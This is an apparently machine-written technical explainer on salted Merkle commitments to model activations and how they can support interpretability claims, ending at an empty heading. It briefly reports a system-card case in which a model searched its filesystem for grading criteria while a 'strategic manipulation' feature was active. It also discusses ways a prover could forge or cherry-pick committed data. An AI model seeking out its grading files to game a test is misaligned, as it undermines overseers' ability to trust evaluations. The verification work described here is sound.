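# Salted Merkle commitments to model activations, and what they add to interpretability evidence

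## Activations, hashes and the problem of checking an interpretability result

A salted Merkle commitment to activations is a short string, usually 32 bytes, that fixes the numbers a neural network computed internally on some input without disclosing them. The publisher can later reveal parts of the data, and anyone can check those parts against the string. The cryptographic tools (hash functions, commitments, hash trees) are decades old. They matter to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, because its results rest on internal numbers that outsiders rarely see.

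### From activations to claims

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers that each internal step outputs are called activations. An *activation tensor* is the array of activations at one point in the model, such as one vector per token after layer 20. If each vector holds 4,096 numbers, the tensor for a 1,000-token prompt holds 4,096,000. In bf16, a 16-bit floating-point format common for activations, each number takes two bytes, so the tensor takes about 8.2 MB. Recording one tensor after each of 32 layers produces about 262 MB for a single prompt. The set of tensors recorded from one run is its *trace*.

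Researchers usually capture activations with hooks, small functions that copy a tensor at a chosen point while the model runs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) records traces this way from an otherwise unmodified inference engine. The exact point matters because the vectors before and after a normalisation step are different data, as are the outputs of layers 20 and 21, yet all of these have the same shape and look equally plausible in a file.

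One way to study activation tensors is to train a probe, a small and often linear classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a concept from the activations. Probes take little compute to train, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that they detect only correlations. A probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output, so they recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. Probes are also limited to concepts that someone has chosen to label.

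A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels on the activations of the model under study, that rewrites each activation vector as a few active features. In the notation of *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), an encoder turns a hidden vector of width *d* into *m* feature values, with *m* much larger than *d*. A sparsifying step keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and a decoder uses the remaining values to approximate the original vector. Not every SAE natively uses this "top *k*" rule, but it is a convenient example. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE for GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. Features come without names, so researchers look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and label it by what those texts have in common, though the label is a hypothesis until further tests support it.

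Interventions change activations during a run. In activation patching, a researcher takes activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is", substitutes them at the same point in a run on "the capital of France is", and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Ablation deletes a component's activations. Steering adds a vector to the activations, often the decoder direction of an SAE feature, and samples the model's continuation. An intervention result therefore depends on at least two runs, one with the change and one without, and a reader needs to know what happened in both to check it.

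### One feature on one transcript

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains a good example. Researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those on which certain features reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the filesystem for files about how its task would be scored and eventually found files that specified the grading criteria. A feature the researchers had labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search.

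Readers of the card get a transcript excerpt and a picture of the feature, with the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. They do not have the activation tensors or the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), so they cannot compute the feature's value or check anyone else's computation of it.

Several things could be wrong with such a number. Somebody could have altered it, or picked it after trying many variants. It could come from another model, possibly by accident. Anthropic writes that it ran these analyses on a variety of early versions of Mythos Preview, and any laboratory with a dozen snapshots on disk can load the wrong one. The capture could also be faulty, with a hook one layer too high or a token index off by one. Nothing in the system card suggests that any of this happened, but an outsider can't rule it out from the published figure alone.

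The numbers could also be correct but misinterpreted, if the feature tracks something other than strategic manipulation. Cryptography cannot help determine what the feature tracks, but it can commit the laboratory to particular numbers, so that an argument about the label at least starts from fixed data.

The laboratory could publish the tensors, but they are large and laboratories have reasons to keep them private. Song lists activations as protected data, along with weight values and hidden prompts. Publishing the tensors after the fact would also not show when their values were last changed.

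### Hashes and commitments

A *cryptographic hash function* takes a string of bytes of any length and returns a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes whether the input is one word or an 8.2 MB tensor. The same input always gives the same output, but changing a single bit of the input gives an output that looks unrelated. The most important properties here are that nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 output (a *collision*), or to recover an unknown input from its output except by guessing inputs and hashing them.

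The hash function works on bytes, so the parties need a canonical encoding, a fixed rule that turns a tensor into exactly one string of bytes. The hash is also sensitive to single bits, so rounding differences between two honest runs of the same neural network are enough to produce completely different hashes.

A *commitment* is a short value that fixes data now and allows its owner to reveal and check it later. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, give the standard construction from a hash function:

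c = Hash(m ‖ r)

Here *m* is the data, *r* is a string of random bytes (the salt) and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The *prover* is the party that ran the model and makes the claim, which is the laboratory in the example above. The *verifier* is the party that checks the claim. The prover computes *c* and publishes it, then later reveals *m* and *r*. The verifier hashes them and compares the result with *c*.

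The commitment is *binding*, meaning that the prover cannot later open it to different data, because that would require a second pair of *m* and *r* with the same hash, which is a collision. It is also *hiding*, meaning that *c* reveals nothing useful about *m* before the opening. Without the random bytes, a verifier could guess *m*, hash the guess and compare the result with *c*. Both properties hold only against parties with limited computing power.

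A commitment binds the prover only once it is published. A laboratory that edits its feature values before committing is bound to the edited values.

### A Merkle tree with four leaves

A single hash over a whole trace would be binding, but checking one token's vector would require disclosing all 262 MB to the verifier. A *Merkle tree*, which Ralph Merkle patented in 1979, avoids this by hashing the pieces separately and then hashing the hashes together in pairs.

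Suppose the trace has four pieces, T₁ to T₄. The prover hashes each piece to get four *leaves*, h₁ to h₄. The prover then hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄. Finally, the prover hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get a single value, the *root*, and publishes it as the commitment.

It is possible to do the whole thing by hand with a toy hash. Let each piece be a single number, and let every hash be a remainder after division by 101. For a leaf, the rule is to square the number and add 17. For a pair of hashes, it is to square the left one and add three times the right one, so that swapping the two changes the result. If the four pieces are 12, 7, 30 and 5, the tree looks like this:

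| Node | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 12² + 17 = 161 | 60 |
| h₂ | 7² + 17 = 66 | 66 |
| h₃ | 30² + 17 = 917 | 8 |
| h₄ | 5² + 17 = 42 | 42 |
| h₁₂ | 60² + 3 × 66 = 3,798 | 61 |
| h₃₄ | 8² + 3 × 42 = 190 | 89 |
| Root | 61² + 3 × 89 = 3,988 | 49 |

The prover publishes 49. Later, the verifier asks for the third piece. The prover sends an *opening*, which consists of the piece itself, 30, and the sibling hashes on the path up the tree, h₄ = 42 and h₁₂ = 61. The verifier hashes 30 to get 8, combines 8 with 42 to get 89, combines 61 with 89 to get 49, and accepts. The verifier has learned the third piece and its position, but has seen only hashes of the other three.

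If the prover falsely claims that the third piece was 3, the leaf becomes 26, the node above it becomes 95 and the root becomes 67. That root does not match the published 49, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The prover also supplies the sibling hashes, and with the toy hash it can change one of them to make a false value pass. If the prover claims that h₄ was 40 instead of 42, then 26² + 3 × 40 = 796 leaves a remainder of 89, and the root is 49 again. This works because the pairs (8, 42) and (26, 40) have the same toy hash. With SHA-256, the prover would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path. The tree is therefore as binding as the hash function it uses.

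The saving grows with the size of the tree, because the number of sibling hashes in an opening grows only logarithmically with the number of leaves. If the prover makes one leaf for each of the 1,000 tokens in a layer, an opening needs at most ten siblings, or 320 bytes, in addition to the 8,192-byte vector, and the prover doesn't have to send the other 999 vectors.

A successful opening proves that the prover had fixed this piece, at this position, by the time the root appeared, but not that a model computed it. Random numbers can be hashed just as easily as real activations. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) acknowledges that a Merkle tree over SAE features does not by itself show that the opened features came from the stated input and output. The verifier needs further evidence for that, such as a rerun of the model,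 a statistical test or a proof of the computation.

The timing of the commitment also matters. Liu criticises an earlier scheme, SVIP, in which the verifier asks for a function of the hidden state after the provider has served the reply. A dishonest provider can answer the user with a cheap model and send only the verifier's question to the advertised one. If the provider has to publish the root before the verifier says which positions to open, it can no longer tailor its answers to the questions. The same rule suits interpretability, with the laboratory publishing the root before the outsider picks the layers and tokens.

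### Schemes built for another purpose

Almost all the published systems that commit to activations address a commercial dispute in which a customer pays for access to a named model but cannot tell what runs behind the interface. Song lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, including using a smaller model or a coarser number format, skipping layers, shortening the context, and reusing a cached answer to an earlier request. Guo and colleagues add overbilling for reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. The customer is in much the same position as the reader of a system card. Song notes that re-running the request is an effective check for a verifier who has the weights, the full context and the random seed, but a customer of a closed model has none of these.

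The designs differ in what the provider commits to. In Song's design, the provider commits to a trace, and the published statement includes its root. Guo and colleagues have the server commit to its logits, the scores from which it picks each next token. Liu's design comes closest to interpretability because it builds a tree over the strongest SAE features at each token, but it uses those features as a fingerprint to detect a substituted model.

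Using such commitments to support an interpretability claim is therefore an application of this work, and it differs from the original setting in some respects. Guo and colleagues assume a provider that cheats to save money, does so on at least a tenth of its requests, and would not pay for extra computation in order to deceive. Under those assumptions random audits are cheap. Even a test that catches only 1% of the bad replies it examines will expose the provider with 95% probability after about 3,000 audited requests. A claim about one feature on one transcript offers no such set of requests to sample, and a laboratory that wanted a striking result might pay for the extra computation. Song's default settings also let a provider skip just under half of the computation, weighted by cost, and still pass. That may be acceptable when checking whether a cheaper model served the reply, but a forged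 vector at one token of one layer would be far too small a change to fail the check.

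## Building a salted root over activation tensors

Song's FlashProve-Next, a system for auditing commercial model APIs, includes a detailed recipe for turning a trace into a salted root. (Despite the name, it is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve.) Song's prover opens leaves only inside a zero-knowledge proof, whereas a laboratory defending an interpretability claim would probably give the opened vectors to an outsider. Most of the recipe works in both settings, but the salts matter more when openings are public.

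### The leaf and the root

For each recorded value *v*, the prover computes a leaf:

leaf = H(leaf tag ‖ address ‖ salt ‖ Enc(*v*))

H is the hash function and Enc is the canonical encoding. The prover builds a Merkle tree over the leaves and then hashes the top of the tree once more:

R = H(root tag ‖ root salt ‖ top of the tree)

The prover publishes the root R. The root and each leaf have their own salt, and every salt is 256 fresh random bits.

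The recorded values include the inputs to every matrix multiplication and attention step, the outputs of each block of computation, and the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer. Logits are not recorded because a checker can recompute them from the final hidden state. This is much more data than most interpretability work needs. For Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model whose residual stream is 1,024 numbers wide, Song's formula gives 13,312 numbers per token per layer. A researcher who trains an SAE on the residual stream needs only 1,024 numbers per token per layer, often from a single layer.

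Each leaf hashes the complete value. An earlier version of the design instead used a short algebraic digest, a linear combination of the numbers and some randomness. Song dropped it because a vast number of short inputs share any given digest, so showing that matching data exists proves nothing. Computing the digest also involves no hash calls from which a security proof could recover what the prover knew. A laboratory could make a cruder version of this mistake by hashing only a summary, such as the 100 largest entries of each vector. It could then choose the other entries later, and an SAE feature can depend on all of them.

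The address records where the value belongs. Song builds it from a key with five parts, which roughly identify the segment of the text, the token position, the step in the model's computation graph, the port (which input or output of that step) and the version. A public function gives every key its own address, so two different values can never have the same one. The order of hashes along a Merkle path also reveals a leaf's position if the verifier distinguishes left from right. Some implementations simplify the code by sorting each pair before hashing, which removes that distinction, so a prover could present token 12's vector as token 13's. Hashing the address into the leaf prevents this.

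Song's design also uses addresses to link consecutive steps in a neural network. Each step's output is the next step's input, and Song gives both the same address, so they share one leaf. If they had separate leaves, a prover could commit to a correct output for layer 20 and then feed something else into layer 21. In interpretability, the equivalent trick would be to give an SAE one vector while the rest of the model used another.

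The tags are fixed strings that keep different uses of the hash function apart. If a tree has no tags and its leaves contain only data, an inner node, which hashes two 32-byte hashes, looks the same as a leaf that holds 64 bytes. Some activations are 64 bytes long. For example, in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, a router that scores 32 experts outputs 32 bf16 numbers. A prover could present an inner node as a leaf and "open" it to 32 meaningless numbers. A verifier who insists on the full path length would also catch this, but a tag adds almost no computation and works even if a verifier forgets to check.

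The root needs a salt only because Song's API permits empty responses, for example when a client cancels before the first token. The tree for an empty response contains only fixed padding leaves, so without a root salt its root would always be the same. Song's privacy proof compares the real system with a *simulator*, a program that knows none of the secrets and must produce output that nobody can distinguish from the real system's. The simulator outputs a random string as the root, which anyone could distinguish from a constant, so the proof would fail without the salt.

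The leak would be tiny, because the API already shows when a response is empty, and a tree's root is unpredictable once any leaf has an unknown salt. A lab that also salts its padding leaves would get the same protection without a root salt.

For the trace, Song uses Poseidon2 as H because it is a hash function designed to need little computation inside zero-knowledge proofs. The openings have to happen inside the proof because public openings would reveal which parts of the model a check had sampled. Even with Poseidon2, opening thousands of leaves inside a proof takes a lot of computation, so Song's newer design commits to one large matrix instead for the keys and values that attention reads from earlier tokens. A laboratory that opens its leaves in public doesn't need to hash them inside a proof, so it can use SHA-256.

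### From a tensor to one string of bytes

In Song's scheme, a block of computation counts as faulty if any value it reads or writes has a non-canonical encoding, the wrong type or the wrong shape. The numbers also have to be finite. The paper itself does not list byte-level rules, but it is easy to see from bf16 what such rules need to settle. A bf16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Here are some values as bytes, in hexadecimal:

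| Value | Format and byte order | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bf16, high byte first | 3F 80 |
| 1 | bf16, low byte first | 80 3F |
| 1 | 32-bit float, low byte first | 00 00 80 3F |
| 0 | bf16, high byte first | 00 00 |
| −0 | bf16, high byte first | 80 00 |
| NaN (one of 254 patterns) | bf16, high byte first | 7F C0 |

The top three rows all represent the number 1, but their hashes are completely different. The number format is the easiest to get wrong, because many numerical tools lack bf16 and researchers often convert to 32-bit floats before saving. The conversion preserves every value, but it doubles the number of bytes and changes every leaf. A byte-order mistake is worse because it can change the values themselves. Reading 80 3F with the high byte first gives about −5.8 × 10⁻³⁹ instead of 1.

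When a model runs in an 8-bit format, each stored code must be multiplied by a scale to give the value it represents, so Song commits to the code and the scale together. The design also forbids format conversion between the step that produces a value and the step that reads it, so the leaf holds exactly what the next operation used.

The encoding also has to include the tensor's shape. A tensor for 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each contains 4,096,000 numbers, and so does one for 2,000 tokens with 2,048 numbers each. If the encoding omits the shape, the hash still binds the prover to the bytes, but the prover can decide later which of the two tensors they represent.

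*Memory layout* may not match a tensor's logical order. Software often transposes a tensor by changing the order in which it reads memory, without moving any data, so a program that hashes raw memory would hash the numbers in the old order. Large models also split tensors across several GPUs. The encoding should therefore specify a logical order, such as all the first token's numbers followed by all the second's, regardless of where they are stored.

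Interpretability researchers can easily produce *negative zero* when they ablate a component by setting its activations to zero. If one researcher overwrites the activations with 0 and another multiplies them by 0, the second method turns negative activations into −0 under the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic. Software treats 0 and −0 as equal, so the two tensors pass any ordinary equality test, but they have different hashes. The prover can either convert every −0 to 0 before hashing or keep the original bits, as long as the prover announces the rule in advance. Keeping the original bits preserves exactly what the model computed but requires anyone repeating the experiment to ablate in the same way.

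*NaN* ("not a number") is the result of operations like 0/0. In bf16, 254 bit patterns all mean NaN, and NaN does not equal itself. The encoding could replace all 254 with a single pattern. Song's finiteness requirement is stricter and rules out both NaNs and infinities. This seems sensible for activations, since a NaN in the residual stream usually means something has broken.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead avoids floating-point numbers. It proves how well a hidden model scores on test sequences that an auditor chooses. The method converts weights and activations to integers at a public scale, pads each table to a power-of-two length and commits to it as a polynomial instead of a string of bytes. Integers have no negative zero or NaN, which removes several of these questions. But the committed activations come from an integer copy of the model, so an SAE trained on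 the original model's bf16 activations might give slightly different feature values on them.

### Labels and identifiers

A vector on its own doesn't show which layer or token it came from, so the leaf has to include labels, and the labels need an unambiguous encoding. If a program joins the layer number to the token number, then layer 2, token 11 and layer 21, token 1 both become "211". Song avoids this kind of ambiguity when encoding API requests by recording the type and length of every field. The encoding also distinguishes a missing field from an empty one.

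The labels also need definitions. "Layer 20" could mean the twentieth layer or the twenty-first, depending on whether the count starts at one or zero. Token positions shift by one if the software inserts a hidden start-of-text token. Song's addresses refer to a specific port in a committed computation graph, which removes most of this ambiguity. A laboratory could publish its hook code, or at least a precise description of each capture point. Intervention experiments also need a label for the run, because the patched and unpatched runs produce tensors with the same layer and token labels.

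Song puts the model and the input in the public statement that accompanies the root, not in the leaves. This statement contains the protocol version, a model identifier, the request, the response and two *nonces*, random numbers that the client and provider each contribute. The client's nonce stops the provider from reusing an old response and its proof. The model identifier is a salted hash of the weights in their deployed number format and the configuration, including hidden system prompts, so it specifies much more than a name like "Mythos Preview" would.

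An interpretability commitment could follow the same pattern, but if the prompt is secret, the laboratory should not publish a plain hash of it as an "input identifier" next to the salted root. Anyone could hash guessed prompts and compare the results with the published one, without needing the model, so salting the activations would not keep the prompt secret. The prompt needs its own salt, or it can go into the tree as another leaf.

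### The guessing attack

Suppose a laboratory studies a model with public weights and publishes an unsalted root over the activations for a confidential prompt. An attacker with a list of candidate prompts can run the model on each one, encode the activations, build the tree and compare its root with the published one. A match reveals the prompt without the attacker having to invert the hash function.

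This is practical when the list of candidates is short enough. On a machine that processes 10,000 tokens per second, a million candidates of 1,000 tokens each would take about 28 hours. A million candidates is enough if the prompt comes from a known benchmark or follows a known template with one unknown name, though it is far fewer than the number of possible prompts.

The attack becomes much easier if the attacker can see individual leaf hashes. Most language models are *causal*, meaning that the vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker can therefore recover the prompt from left to right, trying every possible first token until one matches the first leaf, keeping it, then trying every possible second token, and so on. Qwen3-0.6B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so recovering an unknown 1,000-token prompt would take at most 152 million guesses,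 or a little over four hours at 10,000 guesses per second. Guessing the whole prompt at once would take up to 151,936¹⁰⁰⁰ guesses.

Every opening reveals the leaf hash of a neighbouring token, because it includes the opened leaf's sibling. A laboratory that opens every second token of an unsalted tree has therefore published the leaf hashes of all the others. A laboratory might also release the full list of leaf hashes for convenience, assuming that hashes are harmless.

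The attacker has to reproduce the activations exactly, which offers some accidental protection. As Solberg notes in *Sable* (2026), floating-point results change with the kernel (the routine that runs on the GPU), the batch shape and the order in which the hardware adds numbers. But retrying each candidate with 20 plausible combinations of hardware and software only multiplies the attacker's work by 20. An attacker with leaf hashes also doesn't need every leaf to match. And some activations involve hardly any arithmetic. In many models, the vector that enters the first layer is a row copied from a table with one row per vocabulary entry, so its bytes are the same on every machine.

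Irreproducible activations are also a poor defence against guessing. A laboratory that wants outsiders to check its results by rerunning the model has to make its runs as byte-stable as possible, and doing so helps an attacker just as much. A salt avoids this conflict because an attacker with the right prompt, the right weights and identical hardware would still need to guess 256 random bits.

Secret weights also block the attack, but only while they stay secret. The root is permanent, so if the weights leak or the laboratory releases them later, anyone can test guesses against the old unsalted roots.

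Salts don't protect the activations that the laboratory opens. Whoever receives the vector for token 500 can test guesses about the first 500 tokens by running the model and checking whether the result is close. An approximate match is enough, so rounding differences don't prevent this. If the laboratory opens all the vectors from the start of the prompt, the left-to-right search works again. An outsider who checks activations from a confidential transcript should therefore probably be someone the laboratory would trust with the transcript itself.

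In some cases a plain hash is the better choice. Solberg's system proves the outputs of open-weight models and identifies the weights by an unsalted Merkle root, so anyone with the published weights can recompute the root. A secret salt would prevent that. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also uses unsalted trees, for outsourced training. They cover the starting model, the training data and the provider's intermediate training states, with a position number in each leaf. *OVIG* assumes that the commitments are binding and states that it does not provide privacy during disputes. That is reasonable when the model and data are public, but it would not suit activations from a confidential prompt.

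### Where the salts come from

The simplest design uses one shared salt for all the leaves. The salt takes 32 bytes to store and hides every leaf until the first opening. But the verifier needs the salt to check that opening, and can then use it to test guesses about other leaves against the sibling hashes that came with the opening. A shared salt is fine if the laboratory will only ever reveal the whole trace or nothing.

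With *a separate salt for each leaf*, as in Song's design, opening token 500 reveals that token's salt and no others. The salts for 1,000 tokens take up 32,000 bytes, about 0.4% of the 8.2 MB that the vectors take up. The laboratory has to keep every salt, since it can't open a leaf without its salt.

The third option is to *derive the salts from a secret seed*. The laboratory feeds the seed and the leaf's address into a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the seed. AES-256, a standard cipher, can serve as this function by encrypting a counter, with two 16-byte outputs making one salt. The laboratory stores only the seed, and revealing one salt doesn't help anyone compute the others. Song uses this technique in the one-time proof about the model's weights, where the prover needs the same salts twice and regenerates them from an AES key instead of storing them. With this option,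 privacy also depends on the cipher, and a leaked seed exposes every leaf.

Derived salts also fail if the laboratory reuses a seed for two traces. Two prompts that begin with the same 300-token system prompt produce the same first 300 vectors if the runs are byte-stable. If the salts are also the same, the first 300 leaves are identical, and anyone who sees leaf hashes from both trees can tell that the prompts share a beginning. Opening a leaf in one tree also reveals the salt of the corresponding leaf in the other. Including a unique run number in the derivation fixes both problems. Song gives a related warning about the random masks that hide data in the proofs. The provider must never restore them from a snapshot, because two proofs could then use the same mask, and subtracting one from the other would cancel it.

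If the salts leak, only privacy is harmed, because anyone can then test guesses about the activations against the root, as they could with an unsalted one. Song points out that the security argument against a cheating prover already assumes the prover knows every secret, so leaked salts don't make cheating any easier.

A dishonest prover can also exploit the salts. Suppose nobody is available to choose which tokens to check, so the parties derive the choice from the root. The prover has forged half of the 1,000 vectors, and the rule selects 10 of the 1,000 to check. About one selection in a thousand contains only genuine vectors. The prover can try new root salts until the resulting root selects only genuine vectors. Since the root salt enters only in the last step of computing the root, each attempt takes little more than a single hash, and a thousand attempts take a fraction of a second.

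Song assumes that the prover will try this up to 2⁶⁴ times and checks enough samples that it still fails. This is the main reason the default setting needs 105 samples from each pool of computations. If half the items are bad, the chance that 105 random samples miss all of them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and even 2⁶⁴ attempts only raise it to about 2⁻⁴¹. The alternative is to use randomness that the prover can't predict. In another of Song's modes, the client records a commitment to the response before releasing a random seed. This reduces the samples per pool to 51, though at a weaker security level. Su and colleagues derive the selection from the commitments together with a later value, such as the hash of a future block on a blockchain. These measures are unnecessary if an outsider picks the tokens after seeing the root.

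### How much should one leaf cover?

Take the tensor for 1,000 tokens with 4,096 bf16 numbers each. With one leaf per token, the prover pads the tree to 1,024 leaves, the next power of two. An opening then consists of 8,192 bytes of data, a 32-byte salt and ten sibling hashes (320 bytes), or 8,544 bytes in total. Smaller and larger leaves are also possible:

| One leaf covers | Leaves, with padding | Data (bytes) | Salt (bytes) | Path (bytes) | Whole opening (bytes) |
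|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 4,194,304 | 2 | 32 | 704 | 738 |
| One token's vector | 1,024 | 8,192 | 32 | 320 | 8,544 |
| The whole tensor | 1 | 8,192,000 | 32 | 0 | 8,192,032 |

If the prover salts the root as Song does, each opening needs another 32 bytes for the root salt.

With one leaf for the whole tensor, the laboratory has to send about 959 times as much data to prove a single vector, and the verifier also sees all the other tokens. This design is simpler, though, and would be a reasonable choice for a short public prompt.

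With one leaf per number, the openings would be very small, but the salts would take up 131 MB, sixteen times as much as the tensor. The salts couldn't be left out, because a bf16 number has only 65,536 possible values. Anyone could reverse an unsalted leaf by trying them all, without the model or any idea of the prompt.

One leaf per token suits SAE features and probes, because both take a single token's complete vector as input. To check the "strategic manipulation" feature at one token of a transcript, a verifier needs only that token's leaf and the SAE's encoder. Revealing all 1,000 tokens later takes 1,000 vectors, 1,000 salts and two hashes to cover the padding, which is about 0.4% more data than opening the single large leaf.

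A single 32-byte root can also cover several layers, with only slightly larger openings. For 32 layers, the prover pads 32,000 vectors, or 262 MB of activations, to 32,768 leaves. The path grows from 10 hashes to 15, and the opening grows from 8,544 bytes to 8,704.

When openings are public, the padding can reveal the transcript's length. Two of the ten sibling hashes on the path of token 1,000 cover only padding (leaves 1,001 to 1,008 and leaves 1,009 to 1,024). If the padding leaves are fixed values, the verifier can recognise these two hashes and learn that the transcript has exactly 1,000 tokens. Song's system avoids this because the siblings stay hidden inside the proof. A laboratory that wants to keep the length secret should salt the padding as well.

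Hashing is rarely the bottleneck, but the time adds up in long conversations if the prover rehashes everything after every turn. Song tested a 20-turn session that grew to 18,506 tokens. Rehashing everything at the last turn took 25.57 seconds on one processor thread, while hashing only the new material took less than a second.

### What a valid root leaves open

A published root binds the prover to every vector, address and label in the tree, and the salts hide whatever the prover has not opened. Song estimates that, if Poseidon2 has no exploitable structure, a prover who makes 2⁸⁰ calls to the hash function has at most a 2⁻⁸⁶ chance of finding a collision or a similar flaw.

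A root alone doesn't show that the prover has any data. A laboratory could publish 32 random bytes, call them a commitment to its activations, and never be caught if nobody asks for an opening. A token's vector takes up 65,536 bits and a hash only 256, so on average 2⁶⁵²⁸⁰ vectors share each possible hash. Song observes that almost every root therefore has matching data, so the existence of such data is no evidence that the prover has it. The security proof has to establish that the prover *knew* the data.

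Openings solve that problem, but a forger can still commit to random numbers and open them correctly, with or without salts. A more careful forger could commit to activations from a different model, which would look realistic under any statistical test that doesn't involve the right model.

Adding identifiers to the commitment doesn't prove where the activations came from. If the tree includes the label "layer 20 of Mythos Preview", the laboratory can't later claim that it wrote something else, but the label may have been false from the start. Similarly, publishing a hash of the weights next to the root fixes both the weights and the activations, but someone still has to recompute the activations from the weights to check that they match.

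One of Song's tests shows how easily such a connection can be left out. The system committed to activations from a live run of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, and proved a computation on 64 tiles of its weights in 1.49 seconds without disclosing any activations. Song describes this as a milestone for one component only, because the proof does not tie the inputs to what the GPU produced or the outputs to the text the user received. Even the complete version of the proof shows only that the provider possesses a trace consistent with the model and the response, not which machine computed the trace or when.

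An honest mistake, such as a hook one layer too high, gets through just as easily.

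## Recomputing committed activations and locating a mismatch

The direct way to check whether a model produced some committed activations is to run the model again, but an outsider can't do this for a closed model without the weights. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Trusting What You Cannot See* with AFTUNE, a system that reruns parts of the computation inside protected hardware on the provider's premises. They built it for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train it further on the customer's data) and then serve it.

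The protected hardware is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor that keeps its code and data safe even if the operating system is compromised. It can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, so the customer can confirm that it is the agreed checking program. The weights never leave the provider, and the customer receives only the result of the check.

TEEs are slow and have little memory (16 GB in these tests). Training ViT-Large, a fairly small vision model, took 210.7 seconds inside a TEE and 6.8 seconds outside. AFTUNE therefore runs the job itself on ordinary GPUs, records some of the intermediate tensors, and later recomputes selected parts in the TEE.

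### A grid of blocks

AFTUNE divides a training run into a grid of blocks, each covering a group of consecutive layers over a group of consecutive training steps. If each block spans four layers and eight steps, the first covers layers 1 to 4 during steps 1 to 8. The provider records only the values at the edges of each block. At every step, it records the activations that enter and leave the group of layers, and the gradients, which carry the training signal backwards. It also records the weights and the optimizer's internal state at the start and end of each group of steps. Everything inside the block can be computed from these values.

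Each block's output is the next block's input, so the provider stores and hashes that tensor once. A 32-layer model in blocks of four layers therefore needs nine recorded activation tensors per step, rather than the sixteen it would need if inputs and outputs were stored separately. When the model only answers a request, there are no gradients or weight updates, so the grid is a single row of eight blocks.

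The grid determines which interpretability results a commitment can support directly. If blocks end at layers 4, 8, 12 and so on, an SAE trained on layer 20 reads a committed tensor. For an SAE trained on layer 21, a checker would have to compute that layer from the committed layer-20 tensor.

### One hash over many chunks

Hashing a large tensor from start to finish would hold up training, so AFTUNE flattens the tensor into one long list of numbers, cuts the list into *m* chunks of fixed size and hashes the chunks in parallel on the GPU. The CPU then hashes the results together:

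H(X) = H(h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₘ₋₁)

The formula contains no salt. This does little harm in the setting Jin and colleagues consider, because the customer already knows the training data and can't run the guessing attack without the weights.

The structure is also flat, with all the chunk hashes on one level. To open one chunk, the prover must send every other chunk hash, since the verifier needs all of them to recompute H(X). For the 1,000-token tensor with 4,096 numbers per token and one chunk per token, that is 999 hashes, and the opening takes 40,160 bytes. An unsalted Merkle tree over the same chunks needs ten hashes and 8,512 bytes. The flat opening is still far smaller than the 8.2 MB tensor, but it gives the verifier the hashes of all the other tokens' chunks, which the left-to-right search for the prompt requires.

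Chunks may not line up with tokens either. For Llama-3.1-8B, Jin and colleagues use chunks of 3,072 numbers, but each token's vector has 4,096. Each vector therefore spans two chunks, and opening both would also reveal 2,048 numbers from neighbouring tokens. None of this matters inside AFTUNE, because the TEE always loads whole tensors.

### How AFTUNE checks a block

The customer picks a block after the provider has submitted its hashes. The TEE loads the block's weights and optimizer state, hashes them and compares the hashes with the recorded ones. For each step, it checks the stored activations the same way. It then runs the block's layers on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output. For training, it also recomputes the gradients and the weight update. If any comparison fails, the block fails the check.

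The hash comparison shows that the provider has not changed the stored tensors since committing to them. The recomputation shows that the stored output follows from the stored input, allowing for small rounding differences because the TEE runs on a CPU and the original job ran on a GPU. We measure the discrepancy as the size of the vector difference between the recomputed and recorded outputs, divided by the size of the recorded output.

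AFTUNE does need identical bytes in one situation, when the provider rebuilds weight checkpoints. To save space, the provider can store only some checkpoints and rebuild the rest by repeating the training steps in between. The TEE accepts a rebuilt checkpoint only if its hash matches the recorded hash, so the provider has to repeat those steps with deterministic software and the same configuration. Layers that can't meet this requirement go into separate blocks, with every checkpoint saved.

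The published procedure accepts a tensor if its hash appears anywhere in the block's set of recorded hashes, so a provider might be able to present one step's tensors as another's. Storing each hash under its layer and step would prevent this, as Song's addresses do.

In the threat model, the attacker is a dishonest or hacked provider who controls everything outside the TEE and knows exactly how AFTUNE works. Jin and colleagues assume that the TEE and the hash function are secure, and that the provider published a hash of the base model before agreeing to any contract with the customer. They also advise customers to wait until training has finished before auditing, because a provider who sees the TEE being used during training can learn which blocks the customer tends to check and cheat on the others.

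All the recorded hashes come from the provider under suspicion, so a single check can only show that one block's recorded outputs follow from its recorded inputs. If a customer checks the block covering layers 17 to 20, a pass shows that the layer-20 activations follow from the recorded layer-16 activations, but the provider could have invented the layer-16 activations. Checking layers 13 to 16 would show whether those follow from the recorded layer-12 activations, which could also be invented. The chain ends at the customer's own input and the base model's published hash, which the provider couldn't choose freely. An outsider who wants to connect a layer-20 feature to a prompt therefore has to check five of the eight blocks. Random checks of a few blocks may deter a provider who takes shortcuts in every block, but they can miss a single forged block near the input, which can change all the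 later activations that an SAE is applied to.

### Overhead and detection rates

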